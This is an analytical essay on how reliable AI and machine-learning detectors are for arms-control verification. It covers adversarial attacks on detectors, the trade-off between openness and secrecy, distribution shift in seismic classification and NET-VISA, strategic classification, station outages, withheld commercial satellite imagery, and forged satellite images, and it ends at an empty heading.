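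Researchers concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because the attacks are hard to carry out and partly because an enemy often has cheaper and more effective methods that don't involve AI. In their test of software that identifies speakers, an attack designed with AI lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%, while two cruder ways of degrading the recording lowered it to 56% and 32%. This is reassuring for someone choosing detection software, but less so for a treaty partner, who misses a hidden weapon whether it was concealed by ordinary means or by fooling the software.

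Judgements about what is practical can also go out of date quickly. During the RAND study, other researchers published an attack on voice recognition that, unlike the RAND team's own example, needed no inside knowledge and worked through the air. AI has improved a lot since 2022, so a state would probably need less expertise today. But satellites are still just as far from the ground, and the owner still can't choose the angle of the picture. In May 2026, Jingjie He observed that researchers still need to study camouflage designed to fool AI, which suggests that the question remains open for satellites.

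### The disclosure problem

A state that may face an accusation based on a detector's results will want to know whether the detector makes more errors in that state's region and whether its builders could have biased the results. But the access needed to check this also reveals the detector's weaknesses.

The test-ban system is mostly open. Every government knows where the IMS stations are, because the treaty's published text lists their locations. Members can also study how the CTBTO processes the data, including with NET-VISA. Zhang and colleagues advise the US military to do the opposite and protect its models' internal settings and training data. The CTBTO could hardly follow that advice without losing the confidence of the states whose data it processes.

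RAND's study includes a rare measurement of how much such information helps an attacker. The team built a simple program that classified 73% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Program's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the internal settings | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
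| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Complete secrecy saved the defender only ten percentage points. An attacker who knew nothing about the program built a substitute, prepared an attack on that, and did nearly as well as one who knew the program. If real detectors behave the same way, openness helps attackers little, and a treaty organisation should choose it for the sake of trust. The test is weak evidence that they do, because the program was basic, the pictures were tiny and fairly uniform, and the attacker could alter every pixel. The team recommended repeating the measurement on the models the military uses.

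A secret spare detector gives a defender something to switch to if an opponent steals the first, but splitting the training data between detectors can make each one less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this with three models. Because each had less data to learn from, its accuracy under attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on everything. An agency with plenty of data could avoid that loss, but confirmed examples of treaty violations are very scarce.

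Reading a program's code may not reassure a suspicious government. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a policy paper on inspecting AI in weapons such as drones, notes that software produced by machine learning can be too complex for even the best engineers to decipher. States also guard their systems closely, so Mittelsteadt proposes opening only the parts that matter to a treaty. A government could similarly keep its detector's program secret but let others examine the images and reasons behind an accusation.

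A government can learn more by running a detector on cases it chooses, because it can see how often the program is wrong, but the attackers of KataGo had the same kind of access. NET-VISA may be less exposed than a large neural network because it records the evidence for each event in a form that analysts can check. Knowing the software also doesn't give a state control over the waves that an explosion sends to the stations. We can't tell from either point how much a determined state would gain from studying NET-VISA.

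Better monitoring software also exposes more of the monitored party's secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of AI agreements, where records of computer use could disclose how a laboratory works. The monitored party has to consider both what a rival can learn from the data today and what better software may extract from stored data years later.

Even Morić and Korda's plan, which largely lets the owner decide what to uncover, has this problem. They propose watching traffic around warhead stores, and a long record of that traffic might show how a country moves and protects its weapons as well as whether it is cheating.

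Daley suggests that treaty partners agree on exactly what a monitoring channel may reveal, test how much it leaks after repeated use, limit how long anyone can keep the data, and let the monitored party audit all this. These rules would cover only the shared channel, so a government could still draw its own conclusions from its satellites and spies.

### A test that could settle it

Mittelsteadt advises treaty designers to assume that a state with enough will and money can deceive any verification method. On that assumption, verification should aim to catch the deception in time to respond and to keep a would-be cheater unsure of success. Both aims depend on the detection rate against an opponent who is trying hard to evade detection, and none of the experiments above measured that rate for a treaty detector.

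An independent team could test whether a detector withstands an opponent who adapts. The team would have the same access to the detector as a treaty member and could change its approach whenever an attempt failed. The detector's operators could respond, but the analysts would not know which sites were part of the test. The team would use real objects wherever possible, because RAND's simulated results held up poorly outdoors. Two states could run such a test for satellite monitoring with harmless mock-ups, but for a nuclear test ban, the team could only test the software on artificial or historical recordings.

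The operators would have to report false alarms alongside detections, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. They would also have to report how much effort the team spent, as the Go researchers did. An 80% detection rate means little if readers don't know whether the team worked for a week or three years.

The number of attempts also matters. If the detector catches every attempt, that number determines the lower limit we can put on its true detection rate with 95% confidence.

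| Independent attempts, all detected | True detection rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Supporters of remote monitoring need fairly few attempts to make their case. In the earlier example, two would be enough for the 20% threshold under the heavy penalty, and five for the 50% threshold under the light one. Near certainty would require dozens. The attempts would have to be truly different, because fifty copies of one disguise count as a single attempt.

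Publishing everything would show cheats how to evade detection. Daley proposes that a panel trusted by all sides should run sensitive tests, keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions with their margins of uncertainty. The parties would agree beforehand on what the attackers may do, disclose who is paying, and have another team repeat the work. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban treaty's verification system.

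By measuring a detection rate, such a test would narrow the range of assumptions about evasion that people could defend, but it would not settle how much risk to accept. Daley recalls that both sides in the test-ban debate appealed to the same real but uncertain method of evasion. Opponents assumed that it would work well, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

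The panel would also have to repeat its test as attack methods improved and whenever the detector changed. KataGo was safe from the ring attack only until someone trained a new attacker. The CTBTO plans to keep NET-VISA's settings fixed for a year or more at a time, so a testing team would have a stable target and could schedule the next round for when the settings change.

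## Whether detectors recognise violations unlike past data

A detector can fail even if nobody has studied it, because the next violation may not look like the earlier ones. This mismatch between old and new data, called distribution shift, is a common problem in machine learning. A shop whose sales forecasts go wrong can collect new figures within weeks, but a treaty organisation may wait a decade for another nuclear test and has to recognise it the first time.

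### Six tests at one site

North Korea has carried out the only known nuclear tests of this century, in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016 and in 2017. All six took place at the same site, Punggye-ri. For a machine learning program, they are closer to one example than to six, because the seismic waves passed through much the same rock on their way to the monitoring stations. Waves from a test in another country would pass through different rock and travel different distances to the stations.

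The nuclear powers set off about 2,000 explosions in earlier decades, and researchers have learned from some of them. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1990 study in which a neural network distinguished Nevada nuclear tests from earthquakes 97% of the time. But the recordings of past explosions come from a few test sites and old instruments.

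Chemical explosions are the usual substitute. Kong and colleagues gathered about 8,500 recordings of 90 underground blasts from four American experiments, in Nevada, in Wyoming, near Mount St Helens and around the Salton Sea in California. They cut each recording at 21 slightly different starting points, which gave them about 178,000 explosion samples. This technique is standard and sensible, but it doesn't add any new kinds of rock, because the samples still come from the same 90 explosions in four places.

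Physics gives some reason to expect that detectors will recognise tests at new sites. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it produces strong P waves and relatively weak S waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger S waves. That difference should appear in some form wherever the next test takes place.

### NET-VISA in a quiet region

NET-VISA's probability model includes a map of past earthquakes, so it gives a possible event under Japan a higher starting probability than the same event in a region where earthquakes have been rare. Reviewers asked whether the program would miss a nuclear test in such a region.

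The developers had given every location some probability, so the map rules none out. They also checked how much the map affects an event's final score. In a trial on 2013 data, North Korea's test that year had an event score of 821.5 and a location term of only −12.7. Across events in the trial, the location term ranged from −4.4 in the most likely place to −23.8 in the least likely.

The location term is the logarithm of a probability, so it is always negative. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence raises or lowers the total. The developers compared the two numbers directly, which makes sense if the event score is a logarithm too. The program's cut-off, a ratio of one, is zero on that scale. If the same signals had come from the least likely place in the trial, the score would still have been about 810.

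This answer is convincing for an explosion of that size but much less so for a faint one, because a weaker signal adds fewer points while the location term stays the same. The table below combines invented station evidence with the real location terms from the trial.

| Evidence from stations | Likeliest place (−4.4) | North Korea's test site (−12.7) | Least likely place (−23.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
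| Clear signal, 800 points | 795.6, kept | 787.3, kept | 776.2, kept |
| Five stations, 25 points | 20.6, kept | 12.3, kept | 1.2, barely kept |
| Three stations, 15 points | 10.6, kept | 2.3, kept | −8.8, deleted |

With three stations, whether the event stays on the list depends only on its location. North Korea's test site was not the hardest case, because its location term was nearer the likely end of the range.

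The smallest North Korean test, in 2006, does not settle the question either, because even the older program, which has no map of this kind, listed it with 13 usable signals. The IDC put its magnitude at 4.1, and ground motion is roughly 20 times smaller at magnitude 2.75, the size of the disputed 2020 event near Lop Nur.

The developers could remove the map, but analysts would then presumably have more false events to delete. When unrelated signals happen to fit an event under a quiet plain, the map's low odds for that place are a good reason to doubt the event.

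Some evidence favours the program. Analysts accepted many events that only NET-VISA had proposed between July 2018 and September 2019, and these showed no general bias towards particular regions, although IDC staff wanted to study regional differences more closely. The program also begins its search with P waves, which explosions produce strongly. But neither point establishes the detection rate for faint explosions in quiet regions, which is needed to answer the reviewers' question.

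### The same explosion against a different background

Distribution shift can also come from the background, even if the explosion exactly matches an earlier one. In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that earthquake signals cannot effectively mask explosion signals. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) tested that conclusion at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*.

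They used a correlation detector, which works quite differently from NET-VISA. It stores the recording of a known explosion as a template, compares incoming data with it, and flags close matches. Such detectors are very good at finding small explosions that repeat an earlier one at the same place, but they are not designed to find anything else.

Few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, so the team made their own. They scaled down real recordings of explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones, then inserted them into real recorded data, some with earthquake signals and some with only ordinary noise. Carmichael preferred this to simulating small explosions because their high-frequency signals involve "too many unknowns", according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). The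 team knew where every inserted signal was, so they could count how many the detector found.

The same detector found the same small buried explosion 97% of the time in ordinary noise but only 37% of the time amid earthquake signals.

An earlier conference paper, *Why Waveform Correlation Sometimes Fail* (Carmichael, 2015), suggests why correlation detectors have trouble with earthquakes. The detectors decide whether the data contain a scaled copy of the template or no signal at all, but real data often contain waves from another source that partly resemble the template. In 2015 Carmichael was concerned about false alarms, because earthquakes near a test site could trigger the detector, and derived new detectors that allow for unknown background earthquakes.

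The team found a similar effect among natural earthquakes. During swarms, in which many small earthquakes overlap, the detection rate fell from 92% to 16%. Carmichael concluded that seismologists may be greatly undercounting the earthquakes in swarms. Machine learning programs learn from the lists those seismologists compile, so an undercount would affect them too.

The 37% comes from one type of detector, one group of sensors and one test site, and a scaled-down recording may differ from a real small explosion, so the figure is not the chance that the IMS would catch a hidden test. Monitoring agencies also look for other evidence, such as radioactive gas. The Seismological Society notes that an earthquake at the same time would be unlikely to hide an explosion completely. Still, a detection rate of 97% means little without information about what else the sensors were recording.

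### Neural networks in unfamiliar territory

A correlation detector recognises repeats of one event. Neural networks learn from many events, so they should be better at detecting a new one. Several teams have tested this by training a network on data from one region and testing it on data from another.

Kong and colleagues trained networks to separate explosions from earthquakes and measured the results by AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen explosion a higher explosion score than a randomly chosen earthquake. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On new recordings from the regions it had trained in, a network reached 0.99, while a much simpler method that used only the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength reached 0.87.

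The team then trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, leaving out each region in turn. The network did significantly worse in the unfamiliar region, while the simple ratio lost little accuracy. A network that also received the ratio did best in every test, though it too was less accurate in unfamiliar regions. Kong and colleagues think networks become highly tuned to their training data. They also warn that a network may learn where or when explosions usually happen instead of learning features of the waves.

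Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination in the Pacific Northwest*, sorted about 200,000 recordings into earthquakes, explosions, noise and surface events such as rockfalls and avalanches. In one of their simpler programs, the hour of the day was among the most useful inputs, because people usually set off blasts during the day. That pattern holds for quarries in Washington and Oregon, but it shouldn't be expected to hold for nuclear tests.

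Their best neural networks, which did not use the hour of day, classified 92% to 94% of recordings correctly and did nearly as well on 10,000 recent events from the same regional network. The second result is a success because routine data are messier than the selected recordings used for training.

The networks did worse on landslides and avalanches from around the world and on explosions recorded at close range. One of them often mistook the surface events for explosions and vice versa. In a treaty system these errors would be false alarms and missed violations. The team added 1,866 recordings of the surface events and 2,502 of the nearby explosions to the training data. The retrained network recognised surface events better but still did poorly on nearby explosions, whereas the original version had shown the opposite pattern. Combining the network's outputs over a whole recording reduced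 both errors, and a smaller network with more layers did better on unfamiliar data.

Researchers at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that runs seismic stations, have applied neural networks to recordings from arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over a small area. At the CTBTO's 2025 science conference, Kohler, Dando and colleagues reported that the networks had brought clear improvements for events in northern Europe (*Assessing deep learning for seismic array processing pipelines*, 2025). A later study by the same group, described in July 2026 by Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, used 30 years of array recordings. Its most accurate method combined the sensors' signals in the traditional way before passing them to the network.

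The network did not work well outside the areas it had trained on, mainly because it struggled with S waves. It had little trouble with P waves, which is encouraging for detecting events because the search can start from those. Identifying the events may be harder, since the ratio that helped Kong and colleagues' networks in new regions requires measuring both kinds of wave. The researchers expect training on data from around the world to help, and the IMS has plenty of such data on earthquakes, but not on explosions.

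### New instruments in the same place

Even data from the same region can be unfamiliar to a detector if the instruments change. Seismologists around Ostrava, a Czech mining district, need to tell mining tremors from natural earthquakes and quarry blasts. In *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region*, Skotnica, Pecha and colleagues (2025) trained a network on about 40,000 recordings from 1992 to 2002, then tested it on recordings from a station that monitors the area today.

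They scored it with macro-F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of labels that are correct, and gives each type of event equal weight. Accuracy would have been misleading, because a program that called every event a mining tremor would be right 92% of the time on the old recordings but have a macro-F1 of only 0.32.

| Training data | Macro-F1 on the modern station | Macro-F1 on the old recordings |
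|---|---|---|
| Old recordings only | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Modern recordings only | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Old recordings, then further training on modern ones | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Both together | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The network trained on old recordings labelled about two-thirds of the mining tremors recorded at the modern station as natural earthquakes. The mining had not changed, but the modern sensor records slow background vibrations that the old ones suppressed, and slow, weak signals in the old data had usually come from natural earthquakes. A detector trained on Cold War recordings of nuclear tests would probably have similar problems.

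Skotnica and colleagues partly repaired the fault without new labels by filtering the slow vibrations out of both sets of recordings. The score on the modern station rose from 0.39 to 0.61, still far too low to be useful. Training on labelled modern recordings worked much better, but the network still recognised only 32 of 46 natural earthquakes in the test. The team concluded that the network was limited by having only 107 modern examples of natural earthquakes to learn from, not by its design. A treaty detector would have far fewer nuclear tests to learn from.

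The Ostrava failure was at least obvious, because thousands of tremors suddenly had the wrong label. A shift that made a detector miss explosions would not produce thousands of wrong labels, so the list of events would look normal.

### When the detector causes the shift

Rocks and sensors change for reasons unrelated to the detector, but people may change their behaviour because of it. Computer scientists have developed two related theories of how this happens, both using civilian examples.

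*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school might therefore choose pupils by the number of books in their homes. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads, and the number becomes a poor predictor of how well their child will do.

Hardt and colleagues define strategic classification as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to accept a case and −1 to reject it. The Contestant, whose true situation is x, may present a different situation y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses

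Δ(x) = the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible.

The Jury wants the rule to classify the original x correctly, although the rule receives only Δ(x). Moving from rejection to acceptance gains the Contestant 2 points, so it makes a change only if doing so takes less than 2 points off its payoff.

Suppose the school wants children whose homes had at least 100 books to begin with, and each extra book costs a family 0.05 points. Families will buy up to 39 books, which cost 1.95 points, but not 40, which cost 2. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with 61 or more will get in. If it sets the bar at 139, a family with 100 books will buy 39 more and get in, but a family with 99 would need 40 and won't buy them. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, although some families have wasted money on books.

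A designer who knows the cost of pretending can therefore defeat this sort of gaming without keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues proved that good rules can be computed efficiently for a broad class of costs like this one. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and also when their estimate of the spammers' costs was substantially wrong.

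For general costs, finding a nearly ideal rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a rule that only outperforms similar rules can be too hard to find, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

Estimating the costs is harder in treaty monitoring. Outsiders can reasonably guess the price of a book, but a government's cost of disguising a weapons programme is uncertain and probably secret. The spam example suggests relying on features that a cheat cannot give up. A spammer who removes a link to malicious software defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, a country that wants a hundred missile silos has to dig a hundred holes, even if it conceals them.

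Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust alternative, because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The second, broader theory comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

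They measure how well a program does with the performative risk:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ stands for the program's settings, ℓ is the size of its error on a case, and D(θ) is the mix of cases that appears once the program runs with those settings. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed, but in this setup it depends on θ, so the developer cannot tell how good new settings are from data collected under the old ones.

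The usual response is to retrain repeatedly, each time choosing the settings that work best on the data that resulted from using the last version. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank didn't act on its forecasts. When it does act, the default rate rises above 70% by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast is above 50%. The bank forecasts 70%, raises its interest rates and sees 74% default. It retrains and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the default rate settle at 75%.

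Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point and prove that retraining will reach one under two conditions. The error measure must have a suitable mathematical shape, and a small change in the settings must cause a small enough change in the cases. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. In the bank example, it would not settle at 75% if each extra percentage point in the forecast raised defaults by more than one percentage point. A stable point isn't necessarily the best outcome. The bank's forecasts are accurate at 75%, but its own interest rates caused some of the defaults.

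Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of their theory, performative prediction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that strategic classification starts from assumptions about what people want and what they must give up to change, while performative prediction assumes that cases shift smoothly as the program changes. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes later proofs that cover more complicated settings but all still require the shift to be regular in some way.

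A large population of borrowers may well change its behaviour only slightly when a model changes slightly, but a single government could respond to a small improvement in a detector by switching to an entirely different plan. The attacking program in the Go experiments switched plans in this way when researchers blocked its first trick. The convergence proofs therefore give a treaty organisation little reassurance, though they do explain why a detector's past accuracy can become unreliable as soon as people start to act on its results.

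### Retraining needs labels

The bank has another advantage because it eventually learns who repaid, while a monitoring agency learns about a violation only if somebody discovers it. If the detector and the analysts both miss a new kind of violation, its recording stays in the archive labelled as an ordinary tremor or noise. Retraining on that archive then teaches the detector to classify similar signals the same way.

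NET-VISA has this problem because it learns from the analysts' work. If the analysts missed a faint explosion, any signals from it would count as false detections at the stations that recorded them. One such mistake would hardly affect the settings, but retraining on more of the analysts' events would not correct it.

Even openly conducted explosions can be mislabelled as earthquakes. During the Salton Sea experiment, the US Geological Survey listed 76 earthquakes in the area, but six were the scientists' own blasts. Other researchers later found the error, presumably with help from the experiment's records. They would not have such records for a hidden nuclear test, because the state responsible would not publish its time and place.

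Retraining is still worthwhile once someone has identified a new kind of case. Training on old and modern recordings together gave the Ostrava team a network that worked on both, while further training on modern recordings alone ruined performance on the old ones. An agency that adds a newly discovered violation to its data should therefore keep the old cases and test the program on them again. It should also search its archives with the retrained program, because earlier violations of the same kind may have gone unnoticed.

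### How to test for the unfamiliar

Developers can measure this weakness by withholding some cases from training and testing the detector on them. Kong and colleagues did this with one region, and a treaty organisation could require the same of any detector it adopts. The test should withhold whole sites and types of instrument, because a random selection would put recordings of the same explosion in both the training and the test data.

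For NET-VISA, the IDC could prepare the map and other settings without data from a quiet region. It could then insert recordings of known explosions, scaled to various sizes, into the data from the stations that cover the region, much as Carmichael and colleagues did in Nevada. Running the program again with the same location term everywhere would show how many explosions it missed because of the map, and how many false events the map had removed. The IDC would need to report results separately for events recorded by three, five or ten stations, because an average dominated by clear signals would hide missed explosions that only a few stations recorded.

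If the map made little difference even to the faintest events, the developers' answer to the reviewers would hold in general. If many faint explosions disappeared in quiet regions, the IDC could lower the cut-off there and accept more false events. For neural networks, the important comparison is between regions they trained on and regions they did not. A gap as large as the one in Ostrava would be a good reason not to let a network help decide which events analysts see.

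The number of independent explosions will limit what anyone can conclude, however many recordings there are of each. Mining companies could help supply more. Whenever a state voluntarily reports a large blast under the treaty, with an exact time and place, the IDC gains a labelled explosion, possibly in a region where it has none. Quarry blasts are imperfect substitutes for nuclear tests, because miners often fire many charges in sequence, while a nuclear device explodes all at once. Single blasts set off for research, like the 90 that Kong and colleagues used, are more similar to nuclear tests but much rarer.

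## Whether the images and sensor data are complete and genuine

A detector can analyze only the data it receives. If a station stops sending data or somebody has altered an image, the software can work as designed and still give the wrong answer, and an analyst who sees the same data may do no better.

In the invented NET-VISA example from earlier, two silent stations cut the event's score from 81 to about 3.2. If those stations had been switched off, their silence would not have been evidence against the event, and the correct score would have been 81. The software therefore needs a record of which stations were working. But that record can't replace lost data, because the score would have dropped from 81 to 2.7 if one of the four stations that recorded the event had also been off.

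### Stations that stopped sending

The states that host International Monitoring System (IMS) stations usually run them too. Until the test-ban treaty enters into force, sending the data to Vienna is voluntary, so a state can stop without breaking any binding rule.

In its 2020 compliance report, the US State Department complained that China had been blocking the CTBTO's access to Chinese seismic sensors. It referred readers with clearance to classified reports, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from a Polish foreign policy institute. The CTBTO responded that data from China's five certified stations had arrived without interruption since the end of August 2019, after a break that began in 2018. China called the accusation groundless. There had evidently been a gap, and the dispute was over its cause. By the CTBTO's dates, the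 gap ended about ten months before the tremors near Lop Nur, so it does not explain why there is so little evidence about them.

Russian stations stopped sending data at a more suspicious time. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five employees of Russia's state nuclear company, and radiation rose briefly in a nearby city. Two days later, the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August.

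The CTBTO said the station operators had reported communication and network problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the accident was not the organisation's business and that sending radionuclide data was voluntary. Some of the stations were soon working again and sending the data they had stored.

If each station were offline on 2% of days and outages were independent, two particular stations would both be offline on one day in 2,500, and four on about one day in six million. But stations in one country may share a communications network and an operator, so a single fault can take several offline at once. The timing of the Nyonoksa outages is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that anybody ordered them.

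The usual reply to the problem of missing data is that the network has many stations and no state controls more than a few of them. Nyonoksa supports this, because IMS seismic and infrasound stations recorded the explosion anyway. However, radionuclide data could have shown what the explosion released, which the seismic and infrasound data could not. The reply is also weaker for small events, because the nearest stations may be the only ones that record them, and those stations may belong to the suspected state.

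Some gaps in the data can be filled later. A seismometer that kept recording while its link was down can send the stored data once the link is restored, but air samples missed while a sampler was switched off can't be recovered.

### Images that companies withheld

No treaty network supplies satellite images. Governments have their own satellites, but everyone else depends largely on companies, and in 2026 the main American companies restricted their release of images of the Middle East.

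Planet Labs, a Californian company, runs more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the world's land once a day. It restricted its imagery in response to the war that began on 28 February with US and Israeli strikes on Iran. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) gives the fullest account of these restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | Area | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran | New images held for 96 hours |
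| About 10 March | All of Iran and nearby allied bases added | New images held for 14 days |
| 4 April | Iran and the wider conflict region | Images from about 9 March onwards held indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Early July | Middle East | Planet released the withheld archive |
| November | The Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon | News outlets again described limits at US request |

Planet said it imposed the two-week delay so that adversaries could not use the pictures to attack allied personnel and civilians. In April it told customers that the US government had asked every satellite image provider to withhold pictures of the region (Shakil, 2026, for Reuters). Vantor, the other large American provider, told CJR that it had received no explicit request and was applying its own policies. Vantor had already said that it never gives news outlets pictures of American or allied forces, according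 to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

It is unclear which restrictions have applied since July. That month, Planet released images that gave one of the clearest views yet of the damage to Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). But on 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) ("Satellite images of the Middle East war withheld at Washington's request") described limits affecting Gaza and southern Lebanon. These may be new, or older limits that Planet never fully lifted.

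American law already lets the government order such a hold. Since 1992, every US company that photographs the Earth from space has needed a licence with a "shutter control" clause, which lets officials make it withhold images for national security reasons. The government has never formally used this power, according to CJR. In rules from 2020, it promised that any restriction would cover the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". That promise presumably doesn't apply when a company agrees to a request, and refusing can be difficult. American defence and intelligence agencies provide up to 59% of some satellite companies' revenue, according to the Israeli news site MigNews (2026), citing a New York Times investigation.

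Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies agreed that adversaries should not be able to choose targets from commercial images, but thought a two-week delay was enough to prevent that. He suspected that the longer hold was due to embarrassment over what the images had revealed. In *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, Abdel-Ghani (2026) writes that the limits obstruct work such as monitoring Iran's nuclear programme.

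For arms control, the harm from withholding images depends on how long a violation stays visible. A field of missile silos takes years to build, so a four-month hold would hardly matter as long as the satellites kept taking pictures. SatNews (2026) explains that Planet kept collecting images and used software to hide them from customers, which is why researchers could reconstruct the missing months in July. A missile loaded into its silo in 12 hours would also appear in the archive eventually, but perhaps too late to meet Paul Nitze's test for effective verification, which is that the other side can respond in time.

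The archive is also less complete for the sharpest images, because many high-resolution satellites photograph what customers order, and customers have little reason to order images they cannot receive.

Users turned to other suppliers, including Airbus, Asian companies and the European Union's free Copernicus satellites. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily provide pictures of the same places, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). But foreign suppliers can be pressured too. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that by 13 July European export controls had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic request from Washington.

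These were wartime measures and might never be used under a peacetime treaty. Still, Morić and Korda's plan relies partly on commercial images. Parties to a treaty could protect access to these images by promising not to ask companies to withhold pictures of declared weapons sites, in addition to promising not to interfere with satellites.

### Forged images

Altering a photograph used to take skill, but in 2021 Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and several colleagues showed that software could do it, in a study of what they called deep fake geography. They trained neural networks on maps and satellite images of cities, then used them to generate fake satellite images of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, near Seattle. One version had low buildings and greenery like Seattle's, and another had tall buildings like Beijing's that cast shadows.

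Zhao's team also looked for ways to recognise the fakes and found differences in colour and fine texture. This was useful, but the team only studied fakes from a generator it had run itself. A newer generator would leave different traces, and a forger could check an image against the published test before releasing it.

The founder of Soar.Atlas, an Australian mapping platform, told the BBC that the number of fake satellite images had also risen enormously during the war, according to *Humanitarian organizations have expressed concern over Iran's restrictions on satellite imagery*. Some people feared that forgers were exploiting the shortage of genuine pictures. This is one company's observation, and it concerns images on the internet, which are far easier to contaminate than a government's own supply. But it suggests that missing data makes forgeries harder to expose, since the quickest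 way to expose a fake picture of a place is to produce a real one.

In July 2014 the Russian defence ministry released satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers in the days around the shooting down of flight MH17. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, compared them with commercial images of the same places, including one it bought that was taken on the day of the crash. Details such as patches of vegetation did not match, and Bellingcat concluded that the ministry had given its pictures false dates.

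#### Why a fake-detector is not enough

A treaty organisation could run every image through software that looks for signs of forgery, but if forgeries are rare, most of the images it flags can be genuine. Suppose one image in 1,000 is forged, and the software catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. Out of 1,000 images, it would flag about 50 genuine ones and usually the forged one, so only about one flagged image in 50 would be a forgery. Establishing where an image came from is more reliable, and there are well-tried ways to do it.

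IMS stations sign their data. Equipment at the station computes a short code from each block of the recording and signs that code with a secret key. The data centre in Vienna recomputes the code from the data it receives and uses a matching public key to check that it agrees with the signed code. Changing even a single number in the recording would change the code, so the check fails if somebody alters the data on the way.

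The signature can reveal only changes made to the data after signing. It can't show that the sensor was recording the ground faithfully, and a block of data that never arrives has no signature to check, although the gap in the time stamps will be obvious. Seismologists can use large earthquakes to check the sensor, because they can calculate when the waves from each one should reach stations around the world. A station whose recordings repeatedly don't match those of its neighbours will stand out.

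The simplest safeguard for satellite images is to order them directly from the company that runs the satellite. A forger would then have to break into the company's systems or win its cooperation, which is much harder than posting a picture online. This protects a government better than it protects the public, who usually see recopied images. It also leaves the buyer dependent on the company and on the state that licenses it.

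Comparing images from different providers avoids that dependence. The Washington Post did this in May 2026 with 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published of damage to American bases in the Gulf region. Up-to-date American images were unavailable. According to Kelevitch, the Post's reporters checked 109 of the images against pictures from Sentinel-2, a Copernicus satellite. CJR reports that they also laid the Iranian images over the latest high-resolution pictures that Planet had released. The Iranian images appeared genuine, and the Post counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites.

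The low resolution of the European pictures limited the check. Each pixel covers about 10 metres, which is enough to confirm that a large building has burned down but not to see whether there is a missile in a silo. Such a comparison would probably miss a forgery that changed only small details. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have given the team full confidence.

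Planet's older images also showed ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in the Iranian release. A set of genuine pictures can therefore be incomplete if an interested party selects them, and neither a signature nor a fake-detector would reveal the omission. In a treaty, the monitoring side should choose the places and times, as Morić and Korda propose for opening silos.

The Post's method works only while there is something to compare. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the blackout removed independent evidence in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people still disagree about what happened. Evidence from the ground was also scarce, because Iran had cut off most internet access (Michigan Public, 2026).

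### Genuine data that people misread

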